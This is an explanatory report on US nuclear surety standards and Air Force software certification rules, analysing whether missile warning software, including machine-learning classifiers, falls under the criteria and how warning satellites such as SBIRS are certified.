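# US nuclear surety rules and the certification of nuclear weapon software: scope, procedure, missile warning and machine learning

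## What nuclear surety is and which documents set the rules

Nuclear surety is the American term for the safety, security and control measures meant to prevent accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. These measures range from switches inside a warhead to background checks on the people who handle it. They also include rules about software, because aircraft and missiles depend on it to prepare and release their weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, describes the aim as ensuring that a weapon always detonates on its target when the President has authorized it and never detonates otherwise.

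Engineers therefore treat safety and reliability as separate properties. Reliability is the probability that a weapon works as designed in the conditions it was built for. Safety concerns how it fails, including in a plane crash, a lightning strike or a fire aboard ship. A burned bomb doesn't have to work afterwards, but it must not produce a nuclear explosion, even if nobody is there to intervene, so designers rely more on passive features than active ones. Modern requirements call for two "stronglinks" in each firing set, which are gates that block electrical energy until they receive one particular pattern of pulses. One gate opens on a pattern that represents human intent. Designers may not store this pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other gate opens on a pattern tied to the weapon's expected flight path.

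The Departments of Defense and Energy share the work. The Department of Defense has custody of a weapon for most of its life, and the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs, builds and eventually dismantles it. Since September 2025 the Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War, and official papers now use either name. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026) uses the new name in its title, but the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety*, signed in January 2026, still uses the old one.

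### The four standards and their vocabulary

The governing text is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), numbered DoD Instruction 3150.02 and effective from 17 December 2024. It names the President as the sole authority for the use of US nuclear weapons, and it requires positive measures to meet four standards:

1. Prevent a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it has been jettisoned or involved in an accident or incident.
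2. Prevent anyone from deliberately pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon, except when a competent authority directs it or in carrying out emergency war orders.
3. Prevent inadvertent pre-arming, arming, launching or releasing "in all normal and credible abnormal environments".
4. Prevent unauthorized access or unauthorized actions, "by physical or digital means", that may lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized pre-arming, arming, launching or release.

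Most of these words have narrow meanings. Pre-arming sets a weapon up so that arming, launching or releasing it later begins the sequence that ends in a nuclear detonation. Arming readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system, and it includes operating or reversing the devices that keep the weapon safe. Launching means a missile leaving the launch site, and releasing means a bomb or missile separating from an aircraft. A computer fault can therefore violate the standards without causing a detonation. For example, if an aircraft's software pre-arms a bomb by mistake, this violates the standard on inadvertent acts even if the bomb never leaves the rack.

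Positive measures are procedures, administrative steps, safeguards and design features intended expressly to keep weapons safe, secure and under control. Examples include the two-person rule and stronglinks. Normal environments are the storage, transport and combat conditions that a weapon should survive without losing reliability. In an abnormal environment, the weapon need not remain fully reliable, but it must still meet the safety requirement.

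In the instruction's glossary, the Department of Defense defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an undesired event, and adds that the word "does not imply absolute assurance". The department has long held this position. *The DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Elements* (1996), a chapter of an earlier program manual, called for positive measures to provide "acceptable assurance" for continued safe operation. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) takes "prevent" to imply an absolute assurance that nobody can guarantee, but still keeps prevention as a primary goal.

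The departments express nuclear risk as probabilities. For a warhead that has not received its enabling signals, the Department of Energy allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of premature nuclear detonation over the weapon's lifetime in normal environments, and at most one in a million per credible accident. The Air Force found the usual military risk scale too short. The Department of the Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) uses lifetime probabilities of an adverse nuclear event from one in ten down to one in a trillion, and adds three categories above the conventional top category of "high": very high, extreme and existential.

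The Department of Defense defines surety more broadly than the four standards suggest. Its definition covers the measures that ensure there will be no nuclear weapon incidents, no unauthorized detonation and no "degradation of weapon effectiveness" on the way from storage to target. The last item is part of the "always" requirement, so a safety feature that left weapons unusable would itself be a surety problem.

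The previous definition, in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), listed accidents alongside incidents. The 2024 text leaves accidents out and defines a nuclear weapon incident as an intentional act, such as attempted theft or unauthorized use. The omission probably has no practical effect, because the standard on nuclear yield still covers accidents. The Department of the Air Force put accidents back in its own definition in 2026.

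### From "adequate security" to digital means

Deborah Rosenblum, the senior acquisition official who announced the revision in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards*, said that the standards had not changed in substance since 1960. The 1980s wording is available secondhand from the Air Force (1997), which repeated four standards from a Defense Department directive of 8 February 1984. They are close to today's, except that they also forbade "firing". The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program* (1996), the directive that replaced the 1984 one, omits that word. Both directives used the term "safety standards", but by 2013 the department was calling them surety standards.

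Before 2024, the fourth standard required only "adequate security of nuclear weapons" and referred to a separate directive on protecting them. The 2024 version lists the outcomes to avoid, from the loss of a weapon to its unauthorized release, and two ways an intruder might cause them, one of which is by digital means. The Department of Defense defines digital means as methods of logical access to information technology, operational technology and their interfaces, including hardware, firmware and software. It gives modernization as the reason for the change. The department expects the digital equipment replacing Cold War hardware to process information more predictably and reliably, but also to introduce new vulnerabilities to cyberattack.

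The change is smaller than it sounds in the announcement, at least for people who already certified software. In its 2013 directive, the Department of Defense defined security to include protection against sabotage and unauthorized actions, and it listed information assurance among the layers of protection for every nuclear weapon system, so the rules already covered malicious code. The revision moves digital intrusion from the supporting policy into the standards that the military departments use to evaluate every system throughout its life.

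The 2024 glossary, however, still defines "unauthorized access" as close physical proximity to a weapon, which does not fit access over a network. The standard's digital coverage therefore has to come from the definition of "digital means" or from the words "unauthorized actions".

### The chain of documents

Engineers need more than four sentences to design a circuit or review a program, and the detail is in a chain of documents below the instruction. The first is the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which has the same number as the instruction, 3150.02, and sets out the studies, safety rules and certifications required of the military departments. Each department then writes its own criteria.

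The top Air Force document is Policy Directive 91-1, a short text of January 2026 that puts the instruction and the manual into effect for the Air Force and the Space Force. Next is Instruction 91-101, which the Department of the Air Force describes as the parent of a series on safety studies, design criteria and safety rules. Two manuals in that series matter most to a designer. Manual 91-118 (Department of the Air Force, 2023) gives the design criteria for complete weapon systems, and Manual 91-119, *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (Department of the Air Force, 2020), gives those for software. Instruction 63-125, *Nuclear Certification Program* (Department of the Air Force, 2020), belongs to the acquisition series and describes the process an applicant goes through.

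The two manuals carry more legal weight than their low rank suggests. Department of the Air Force Instruction 91-101 treats full compliance with all the safety design criteria, or the use of approved procedures, as enough to satisfy the Defense Department's safety requirements with no further risk management, so for a program that meets every criterion, the criteria are in practice the standards. A program that misses one and substitutes another measure must produce a probabilistic risk assessment showing that the total risk is no higher than "high".

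### Who does what

The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment oversees the whole program and approves the weapon system safety rules, which are the operating rules specific to each system. An assistant secretary responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs develops the policies and standards and oversees the certification processes. The secretaries of the military departments are responsible for the surety of their weapons, for setting design and evaluation criteria, and for certifying procedures, people, hardware, software, facilities and organizations before any nuclear operation.

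The Air Force divides its share of the work between the Air Force Safety Center and the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center. The Safety Center, through its Weapons Safety Division, decides whether a design meets the nuclear safety criteria, a finding called nuclear safety design certification. The Department of the Air Force calls the Safety Center the "independent agency" for this certification. The Nuclear Weapons Center manages the overall certification program. It keeps the master list of certified items, certifies that equipment is compatible with the weapon, and signs the summary letter once an applicant has completed every required step. The applicant is normally a system program office, which acquires or sustains the system under a program manager.

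The Department of Energy is responsible for warheads. It makes the NNSA Administrator responsible for the design surety of every nuclear weapon delivered to the military, and it follows six surety standards of its own. The first two require a positive measure that interrupts each credible path to an unintended detonation, and a second, independent measure in case the first fails.

Under arrangements that the Department of Energy renewed in August 2026, the NNSA also supplies a voting member to the military's nuclear weapon system safety group. It reviews proposed safety rules and decides whether to concur. Disputes that the two agencies cannot settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments.

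### Why the old standard still applies

The instruction contains a short clause that is easy to miss. Changes to the surety standards do not take effect until the department has published the documents that implement them and the military services have revised their own. Until then the existing documents stay in force. The clause spares a program office from a standard with no criteria behind it, but it also means that the date on the instruction is not the date on which the digital standard began to bind anyone. On the public record, most of the chain has yet to catch up:

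| Document | Issuer | Latest public edition | Fourth standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoD Instruction 3150.02 | Department of Defense | December 2024 | Unauthorized access or actions, physical or digital |
| DoD Manual 3150.02 | Department of Defense | January 2014, amended May 2021 | Adequate security |
| Policy Directive 91-1 | Department of the Air Force | January 2026 | Not restated |
| Instruction 91-101 | Department of the Air Force | March 2020, amended April 2022 | Adequate security |
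| Manual 91-118 | Department of the Air Force | March 2020, amended February 2023 | Adequate security |
| Manual 91-119 | Department of the Air Force | March 2020, amended August 2022 | Adequate security |

A certifier using the public software manual therefore still works from "adequate security". The Safety Center is preparing a replacement. According to Segura, in *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria*, it brought together more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, industry and other parts of government for a three-day rewrite of Manual 91-119, partly to keep up with emerging technology, cyber requirements and changing Defense Department standards. The Safety Center expected to publish the result within the year, but the public edition remains the one amended in August 2022. That edition has its own security requirements, so digital threats are less likely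 to be neglected during the delay than the table alone might suggest.

### Missile warning and learned components

All of these rules start from the weapon. A President deciding whether to use one would depend on different machines, the missile warning and attack assessment systems that detect launches and help crews judge whether, by whom and where an attack is under way. Satellites with infrared sensors first detect the heat of a rocket motor soon after ignition. Ground stations process the readings, discard fires and glints of sunlight, and estimate the missile's type, launch point and heading. Some minutes later, long-range radars can detect the missiles in flight, providing a check from a physically different kind of sensor. Crews at warning centers, above all those of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command in Colorado, then judge whether the attack is real and how confident they are.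 If the threat looks serious, the Pentagon's command center holds a conference call with senior commanders and officials that can bring in the President. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so only minutes may remain for a decision. These systems and crews are part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and equipment through which the President is warned, decides and directs nuclear forces. For the safety and security of nuclear command and control, the Department of Defense refers readers of its instruction to Directive S-5210.81, which is classified.

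A learned component is software whose behavior depends on parameters fitted to data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. For example, to tell a missile launch from a forest fire in satellite data, a programmer could write a rule that reports a launch if the source is brighter than one threshold and moves faster than another. A reviewer can read that rule and test it at its thresholds. To build a neural network for the same task, engineers collect many recordings labeled "launch" or "not a launch" and begin with a formula containing thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. A training program runs the recordings through the formula, measures the errors, adjusts each number to reduce them, and repeats the process until the errors are small. The result is a file of numbers and a fairly short program that multiplies and adds them. A reviewer can read every line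 of the program and still not know what the network will do with a recording unlike those in the training data, because its behavior depends on numbers that no one chose individually. Department of the Air Force Manual 91-119 defines software to include external parameters, configuration files and data files that affect the operation of a weapon system, so the definition covers these numbers too.

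## Deciding which software the rules cover

A program office with new software must first find out whether the nuclear criteria apply to it. Under Department of the Air Force Instruction 91-101, the program manager or the operating command identifies items that may need nuclear safety design certification, and the Safety Center's Weapons Safety Division decides unclear cases. The division's Nuclear Weapons Safety Branch determines which requirements of the software manual, Manual 91-119, apply. The answer depends on the definition of a nuclear weapon system, the manual's list of covered software, and its description of the signals that operate a weapon. Missile warning software most likely falls outside the criteria under all three, although several phrases in the documents suggest that it is covered.

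### The definition of a nuclear weapon system

The criteria apply only to nuclear weapon systems, so software that belongs to none needs no further analysis. The Department of Defense defines such a system as a nuclear weapon and a means of delivering it, along with the associated support equipment, facilities, procedures and personnel, and any special vehicles that transport the weapon. Examples include a bomber with its bombs, and an intercontinental missile with its silo and the underground center from which a crew launches it.

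"Support equipment" is the loosest term in the definition. The Department of the Air Force uses it more narrowly than ordinary English does, where a satellite that warns of an attack supports the missiles a President might fire in reply. The department's definition refers to "specialized" support equipment, and its glossary reserves that word for equipment designed specifically for use with nuclear weapons. The glossary also limits support equipment to items such as tools, test equipment and maintenance gear, with their software, and excludes anything needed for "mission operation functions". A warning radar has its own mission and is not used to load or repair missiles.

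The same glossary contains a broader term, "nuclear mission", which includes the systems that support nuclear operations. Warning satellites would easily fit that term, but the department did not use it to decide what needs certification.

The Defense Department's definition outranks the Air Force's and lacks the word "specialized", but this does little to support the argument that the rules cover satellites. The Defense Department's Manual 3150.02 also requires safety certification for non-specialized equipment, meaning equipment that people use with nuclear weapons although it wasn't designed for them. The Department of the Air Force gives truck tractors, semi-trailers and multimeters as examples.

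### The list of covered software

In Manual 91-119, the Department of the Air Force applies its criteria to "nuclear weapon system software" that meets any of five descriptions:

1. Software that handles data for targeting, prearming, arming, launching, releasing or authorizing a weapon, for monitoring its use, or for making it safe.
2. Software written specifically to control essential facility systems, which are the systems in a weapons facility that directly affect the four surety standards.
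3. Programmable logic chips and custom integrated circuits that handle the data described in item 1.
4. Test software that checks the connection between an aircraft or missile and its warhead, or that checks critical components before anyone installs them.
5. Software that fits none of these descriptions but interfaces with software that does.

The department allows three exclusions for facility software. The first covers software that is built into a commercial part, such as a motor controller, and that no one can modify without the manufacturer's authorization. The second covers commercially licensed or open-source software that has been on the market for at least five years. Both require the facility to use the product as its makers intended. The third covers software whose failure cannot harm safety because other features protect the facility. A program office that relies on an exclusion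 should still describe the software in its evaluation and give the reason for excluding it.

The National Security Agency certifies the codes and algorithms in its own equipment, and the Department of Energy qualifies the software in equipment it supplies. This software does not need Air Force design certification as long as it runs in the environment in which the agency qualified it, which includes the processor architecture, clock rate, operating system and compiler. If the Air Force moves the Department of Energy's nuclear software onto hardware that the Air Force maintains and qualifies, the program office has to begin certification.

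The descriptions are so broad that many arguments about scope depend on what their verbs mean. A weather forecast might help a planner choose a target, for example, but few people would say the forecasting program targets a nuclear weapon. The department refers to the manual's third chapter, on Critical Signals, for the meaning of the verbs in item 1.

### Critical Signals and human intent

A Critical Signal is an action or message that helps to activate a critical function, or to disable one for safety. A critical function is one that readies a nuclear weapon for use. The Department of the Air Force recognizes seven types of signal:

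| Critical Signal | What it does |
|---|---|
| Authorize | Unlocks the weapon, for example when someone enters the code for a permissive action link, a coded lock that blocks arming or launch |
| Prearm and prearm consent | Gives the first, reversible consent at the start of a nuclear mission |
| Launch | Starts the rocket motors of a ground-launched missile |
| Release | Separates a weapon from an aircraft |
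| Arm | Readies the weapon so that a signal from its fuze will operate the firing system |
| Navigation validation | Confirms the target's location before the fuze can work, and protects the target data |
| Safing Command | Puts the weapon in a state in which the final irreversible action cannot cause a nuclear detonation |

Each signal's path begins with human intent, which the manual defines as "the action of an authorized human to engage the critical function", and ends with an effect on the weapon. On a bomber, for example, a crew member operates a consent control. The aircraft's computers turn that action into data and send it over digital buses to the weapon-control equipment, which then sends the coded pattern that opens a stronglink. The Department of the Air Force's hardware criteria add safeguards along this path. An aircraft with several crew members needs separate consent controls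 that each person operates independently, and the weapon cannot leave the aircraft without both an unlock command and a release command. If the crew withdraws consent, the lock on the release system closes again. After leaving the aircraft, a guided bomb must also receive a valid navigation signal before it can arm.

The definition of human intent refers to an action, such as turning a key or entering a code. It does not depend on what the person believed or whether the belief was correct, which matters a good deal for missile warning.

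Safing Commands are an exception. The manual treats human intent as implicit for them, so a weapon system may send one without waiting for a person, although software may not ready a weapon for use by itself. The system should send a Safing Command when someone withdraws consent, when it detects a failure that could affect the Critical Signals, or when circumstances change so that a detonation would go against the operators' intent. The August 2022 amendment gave this more emphasis.

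The department describes two ways software can endanger nuclear safety. It can bypass human intent by creating or passing on a signal that nobody authorized, or it can fail to carry out human intent by not sending a Safing Command. Neither description covers software that leads an authorized person to a mistaken decision.

### When a component affects a signal

A signal may pass through dozens of chips, cables and programs, most of which can do little to it. The Department of the Air Force therefore asks whether a component can "impact" the signal, which it can do in either of two ways. It may be able to interpret the signal, treating a particular pattern of bits as a command to prearm rather than just forwarding it. Or it may be able to alter the signal so that it wrongly activates a critical function or keeps the weapon from returning to a safe state. Alteration doesn't count if the receiver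 can verify the signal's integrity and validity. The receiver should also be able to verify the signal's source.

The manual's example is a converter that changes a prearm signal from one digital form to another. If the data are encrypted and the converter has no information about what they mean, it can corrupt the message but cannot turn it into a different valid command. The receiver would reject the corrupted version. The converter therefore has no safety impact on the signal, even though the signal passes through it. Without the encryption, the same converter could change a command without anyone noticing, so it would have a safety impact.

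The manual designates software that can affect a Critical Signal, or stop a Safing Command, as nuclear critical software. The status of other software on the signal path is somewhat unclear. Item 1 of the list includes software that only "transmits" the relevant data, and the manual does not state whether a harmless converter is excluded from the list or is still on it but not designated "nuclear critical". Either way, the program office has to include the converter in a Critical Signal analysis, which traces every signal from the human action to the weapon. The office identifies each component on the path, the effect it could have, and the mechanisms that protect the signal.

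The department makes program offices responsible for designing the system so that the components affecting Critical Signals need as few updates as possible, which gives them a practical reason to keep the set of critical software small. Encryption and separate processors can keep a frequently changed program from affecting the signals.

### The case against covering missile warning

Missile warning comes before the signal path begins. Satellites detect a launch, crews assess it, and the President decides whether to respond. If the President orders an attack, the order goes to the forces, and a crew then performs the actions that send Critical Signals to a weapon. A false alarm could influence all of these people, but the signals would still be authorized and the software in the missile would have worked correctly.

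The surety standards have the same gap. A launch that the President ordered because of a false warning would fall within the second standard's exception for acts that a competent authority directs, and it would not be inadvertent in the engineering sense. Department of the Air Force Manual 91-118 sets numerical limits on inadvertent prearming, launching and releasing, but these limits cover faults and failures "in the nuclear weapons system", not mistakes in the information that led someone to give the order.

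The hardware criteria also treat the order as coming from outside. A weapon must stay locked until it receives authorization through the command and control system. For combat aircraft, safety analysts must assume that the authorization device has already been activated and show that the aircraft is still safe. This assumption is demanding because a program cannot rely on the lock to show that its aircraft is safe. But the analysis therefore starts after the decision to unlock and does not examine whether that decision was sound.

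The Defense Department's instruction also separates nuclear weapon systems from nuclear command and control systems. It lists nuclear weapons, nuclear weapon systems and nuclear command and control systems as separate items that the department's director of operational testing must review. The third item would be unnecessary if command and control systems were already a kind of nuclear weapon system. The reference to a separate directive for command and control also suggests that they are not.

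### The case for covering it

The best argument for covering missile warning software is the word "monitor", since a satellite that watches for missile launches monitors the use of nuclear weapons in a fairly literal sense. The manual's chapter on Critical Signals neither defines the word nor includes a monitoring signal, but the related documents consistently use it to mean checking the state of the weapon itself. Department of the Air Force Instruction 91-101 requires certification for items whose failure could make it harder for an operator to monitor the status of a weapon or its critical components. The department's Manual 91-118 requires that people be able to monitor the weapon's state at any point "up to release or launch". Monitoring in this sense ends at launch, before a warning satellite has anything to detect, and the missiles the satellite detects are usually another country's.

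The argument that warning systems fall under "authorize" is weaker. Warning information helps the President decide whether to authorize an attack, but the Authorize signal operates a lock. The Department of the Air Force defines authorization as the function that prevents unauthorized use and allows the other critical functions to operate. A program that estimates where a missile came from has no role in opening the lock.

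The interface clause in item 5 extends coverage by only one connection, because the software must interface with software in one of the *previous* categories. If any connection were enough, the criteria could spread across military networks from the launch control computer to the radio, then to the command center and the satellites. A warning system that sends its data to a command center, where people read them, has no interface with a weapon's software. Where the clause does apply, the manual refers the reader to regression testing, the lightest of its three kinds of verification.

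The software manual applies to the Space Force, which operates the warning satellites, until that service publishes its own guidance. But it covers only nuclear weapon systems, as it does for the Air Force, so applying it to the Space Force does not by itself bring the satellites under the manual. The March 2020 edition of Instruction 91-101 supports this reading. It did not mention the Space Force, and its list of items requiring certification was nearly the same as the later one. When the Department of the Air Force extended the instruction to the new service, it added no warning equipment to the list.

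A better argument for coverage is that some command and control equipment clearly belongs to a nuclear weapon system. The Department of the Air Force has criteria for communications at the centers that launch missiles, and the glossary of Instruction 91-101 contains the phrase "the nuclear command and control system of a nuclear weapon system". A certifier therefore can't exclude an item just because it is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The boundary lies within NC3, somewhere between the people who decide whether to launch a weapon and the equipment that unlocks and launches it.

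Given these arguments, the most natural reading is that the rules do not cover missile warning. This is not certain, because the Weapons Safety Division has authority over items that fit no category clearly. It could decide that a particular warning program needs certification, though it would have to read the list more broadly than is natural.

### The exemption for mission planning software

The closest precedent is in a note to the definition of navigation validation. The Department of the Air Force exempts aircraft mission planning software from design certification, reasoning that an operator "establishes human intent" when entering the target data into the weapon system. Planners use this software to prepare a flight, including its target data, and a wrong coordinate could send a nuclear weapon to the wrong place. The department exempts the software even though its output ends up inside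 the weapon system, so the software is much nearer to the weapon than a warning satellite is.

If one human action is enough to exclude mission planning software, missile warning software should be excluded too. Several people must act between a satellite's report and a launch, from the crews who assess the report to the crews who operate the weapon.

The department's exemption for mission planning software suggests that the software would otherwise be covered, probably because it handles target data, which the list names. Someone who favors covering warning software could point out that it has no such exemption, but it needs none if it was never on the list. The note containing the exemption also applies only to aircraft, so it can serve only as an analogy for warning systems.

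The analogy is weaker from an engineering standpoint. An operator who enters a target can compare the coordinates with the order and catch a mistake. A President with a few minutes to consider an attack warning cannot check the satellite data, and depends on crews who may depend on software to sort the readings. Under the exemption, the human action counts as decisive whether or not the person has a realistic chance of noticing an error. That may be a reasonable limit for certification, but it is not evidence that the exempt software is safe.

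### Five systems put through the tests

The five hypothetical systems below show how the tests apply to software at different points between the satellite and the weapon. The results assume that each system does only the job described.

| System | Closest words on the list | Where people act | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared launch classifier | "Monitor" | Assessment, decision and launch all come later | Not covered |
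| Sensor fusion software | "Monitor", "target" | Assessment, decision and launch all come later | Not covered |
| Command-center display | "Monitor" | Officers read it, then commanders decide | Not covered if it shows only warning data |
| Equipment receiving launch orders | "Authorize", the interface clause | Crews may or may not handle the order before it reaches the weapon | Depends on the design |
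| Launch control computer | "Launch", "authorize", "monitor" | Crews operate it directly | Covered |

The infrared classifier separates missile launches from other heat sources in satellite data. It has no information about American weapons and no connection to them. Whether the classifier is a set of thresholds or a neural network does not affect whether the rules cover it, because every test of scope concerns what the software does and where its data go. For the same reason, the rules would cover a learned component in a launch control computer.

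Fusion software combines satellite and radar readings into a single track and estimates where the missile started and where it will land. If a commander chose to attack the estimated launch site, the software would have contributed to the choice of a target. Even then, the weapon system would receive its target from an operator or an order, and the precedent of mission planning suggests that the fusion software would remain outside the rules.

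Whether the warning display needs certification depends on what it shows. If it shows only incoming missiles, it is part of the warning system and falls outside the criteria. If it also shows which American missiles are locked and which are ready to launch, an error could mislead an operator about a weapon's status, and Instruction 91-101 requires certification for items that could have this effect. Covered displays need not all be next to the missiles, because the Department of the Air Force requires the main launch control center and at least one other location to monitor the critical status of each launch site. A designer could keep the warning display outside the criteria by putting weapon status on a separate system.

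Launch orders arrive as Emergency Action Messages, encrypted messages through which commanders authorize actions with nuclear weapons. Suppose a receiver only prints the message for a crew, who authenticate it with sealed code cards and type an unlock code into another machine. The receiver never handles a signal that operates the weapon, and its position is similar to that of mission planning software. If a receiver instead passed the unlock information straight to the launch control computer, it would be on the list because it would handle data that authorize the use of a weapon. It would be nuclear critical software if it could interpret the data or alter them undetected. Any cryptographic unit that the National Security Agency supplied and certified would still be exempt from Air Force design certification.

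Such receivers also warrant close examination because a ground-launched missile system must not contain enough information to generate a launch before an Emergency Action Message arrives. The message must supply the missing information or allow the crew to obtain it.

The rules clearly cover the launch control computer's software. It interprets commands from the crew, passes authorization and launch signals to the missiles, and reports their status. A fault in it could create an unauthorized signal or block a Safing Command, so it meets the definition of nuclear critical software and fits several descriptions on the list.

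### What would change if warning data fed a weapon

Suppose engineers connected the fusion software to the launch control computer so that a confirmed attack would start a launch automatically. The criteria would then cover the fusion software, because it would be on the path to a critical function, and the software would fail them. The Department of the Air Force permits a missile launch only through intentional operation of the authorization and launch control devices, and prohibits any other system from authorizing a launch or starting a launch sequence. Better verification could not fix this, because the launch would still start without a human action. The program would need a deviation, the formal approval to field a system that does not meet a requirement.

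The numerical limits would be just as hard to meet. The department requires the probability of an inadvertent programmed launch to be below one in a trillion per missile over the system's lifetime in normal environments. In such a launch, a missile unintentionally enters its countdown and flies to a predetermined target. A warning system that produced one false confirmation in a million years would have about a 3 in 100,000 chance of producing one during a 30-year service life, roughly 30 million times the limit. Testing alone could not demonstrate a low enough false-alarm rate, because large missile attacks do not occur and realistic test data are scarce.

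In a more limited connection, the launch control computer might receive the warning data only to show the crew an alert. The interface clause would then cover the software that sends the data, and the program office would have to show that the connection could not affect any Critical Signal. If the fusion software instead loaded a suggested target into the weapon system without an operator entering it, the reason for the mission planning exemption would no longer apply.

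In Instruction 91-101, the Department of the Air Force treats targeting data that arrive through National Command Channels as valid upon receipt. The weapon system must protect the data from then on, but its designers do not have to establish how the targets were chosen. A target list that drew on faulty warning data could therefore reach a weapon through the proper channel without violating the safety design criteria.

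Automating Safing Commands would be easier to justify. Engineers could design a link that sent one when the warning system withdrew an alarm. The link could operate without a person and not violate the rules, because human intent is implicit for Safing Commands. Its software would still need certification, since a Safing Command is a Critical Signal. It would also need protection against false triggers, because disabling weapons during a real attack would degrade their effectiveness, which is a failure of surety.

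### Other departments and the classified directive

Department of Defense Manual 3150.02 uses broader language than the Air Force's list, but it probably excludes missile warning software too. It requires the military departments to certify nuclear weapon systems, including support equipment and software "that affect nuclear surety". A false attack warning arguably affects surety more than almost any fault in a bomber, but certification under the manual is meant to ensure that equipment does not expose a weapon to abnormal environments, send it unintended signals, or help someone send it unauthorized ones. Warning software does none of these things while people stand between it and the weapon.

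Each military department writes its own criteria, so the Air Force's list does not determine how the Navy treats the software on a ballistic missile submarine. The Navy or the Army could cover different software and still comply with the Defense Department's manual. The five results above apply only to systems under the Air Force's criteria.

For nuclear command and control, the public documents refer to Directive S-5210.81, dated April 2017, which is classified. The Department of Defense gives its title as "U.S. Nuclear Weapons Command and Control, Safety, and Security". A presidential directive of December 2015 with nearly the same title is also classified, as is an instruction on the minimum standards for securing nuclear command and control communications. Any of these might contain software requirements for missile warning, possibly as strict as the Air Force's. So although the public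 texts indicate that Manual 91-119 probably does not cover warning software, they do not show that such software has no nuclear safety requirements.

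## The rules that govern missile warning systems and AI in them

The surety criteria most likely do not cover missile warning, but a new warning satellite or radar must still be certified before the military relies on its reports. It is certified as part of the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system (ITW/AA), which comprises the sensors, computers, communications links and command centers that carry out missile warning and attack assessment. On the public evidence, this certification measures how well a system detects and reports missiles. It is harder to establish whether it also limits the danger of a false alarm, as the surety criteria limit the danger of an inadvertent launch, because most of the thresholds are secret.

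### Who certifies a warning system

The fullest public account of the standards is Strategic Instruction 534-16, issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces. In 2018 the command released the 111-page text, with redactions, to the Nautilus Institute, a research organization that had filed a freedom-of-information request. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, quotes much of the instruction and cautions that a newer version may have replaced it.

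Strategic Command requires warning of an attack on North America to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous" and to meet the ITW/AA standards. Its J65 staff office certifies the data from the infrared satellites. After certification, another staff office, the Missile Warning Functional Manager's Office, uses review boards and configuration control boards to approve changes to the network and its operating procedures. It also checks that the network complies with a Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on its design. NORAD also has an instruction on mission integrity, change control and test control, which the U.S. Air Force cites in its rules for scheduling work at warning units.

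The certification covers the messages a system sends and how well it performs. DOT&E, the Defense Department's operational testing office, described in its fiscal year 2006 report a team preparing plans to certify both for a new infrared sensor, so that it would meet Strategic Command's standards. When the command later certified the second sensor of this type, the contractor explained, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, that the sensor had been shown to provide "timely, accurate, and unambiguous warning data".

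The words "accurate" and "unambiguous" bear on false alarms. Strategic Command divides warning into detection, which picks a launch out of background noise; discrimination, which separates threatening launches from harmless ones; and notification, which sends the result to command centers. The instruction, as Hayes quotes it, ties the ability to do each of these jobs to a rate of "anomalous" reports. The command can adjust this relationship but can never eliminate anomalous reports. For example, if engineers lower the brightness at which a satellite reports a launch, it will detect dimmer missiles but also report more glints and fires. A neural network that scores each heat source would require the same choice, since someone has to decide which score is high enough to report.

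The command makes this choice differently for short-range missiles aimed at troops or allies overseas. These missiles arrive so quickly that regional commanders prefer fast reports and accept more false ones, a policy called "assured" warning. The Theater Event System, which serves these commanders, is formally separate from ITW/AA but shares its satellites and main ground station. A classifier that is acceptable for theater warning might therefore produce too many false alarms for ITW/AA, even with identical sensor data.

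Strategic Command also defines reporting errors for the regional network. A false report is one about an event that did not occur or did not meet the criteria for release, and failing to report a missile that did meet them is a "mission failure". In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which makes an accidental release less likely. A site commander may reduce this to one action in a crisis or war. This saves time but removes the safeguard when a false report would be most dangerous.

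Strategic Command may no longer be the certifier. It was responsible for military space operations when the 2011 instruction was issued, but the U.S. Space Force (2022) described the unit that supplies warning data within ITW/AA as sending that data to US Space Command's warning centers.

### How one satellite system won certification

The Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) shows what the process involves. The Air Force was building it to replace the Defense Support Program satellites, which had watched for launches since the Cold War. It took more than two years after launch for the first SBIRS satellite in geosynchronous orbit to become a certified source of warning:

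| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2011 | The Air Force launches the satellite |
| To May 2012 | Engineers check the satellite and tune its sensors for missile warning |
| June to August 2012 | The program office and the Air Force's test center run joint tests |
| 27 September to 11 October 2012 | The test center carries out a dedicated operational evaluation |
| 27 September to 27 November 2012 | Air Force Space Command runs a first trial period |
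| December 2012 | DOT&E issues a classified report with an open deficiency |
| 15 April to 17 May 2013 | Air Force Space Command runs a second trial period |
| 17 May 2013 | The Air Force accepts the system for operations |
| 23 August 2013 | Strategic Command certifies the satellite and its ground systems for ITW/AA |

In its fiscal year 2012 report, DOT&E judged the system operationally effective, meaning that it could do its job. The system had detected and reported every real or simulated missile event in the tests. DOT&E withheld its second usual finding, that the system was operationally suitable, until the Air Force fixed a deficiency whose nature is classified. A suitable system is dependable and supportable in everyday use. The Air Force ran a second trial period before it accepted the system.

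Some known problems remained after certification. In its report for the following year, DOT&E recorded that the Air Force had satisfactorily addressed one of nine earlier recommendations, was working on five and had made insufficient progress on three. One of these three was to verify that new procedures at the operating unit had fixed reliability problems related to the system's configuration.

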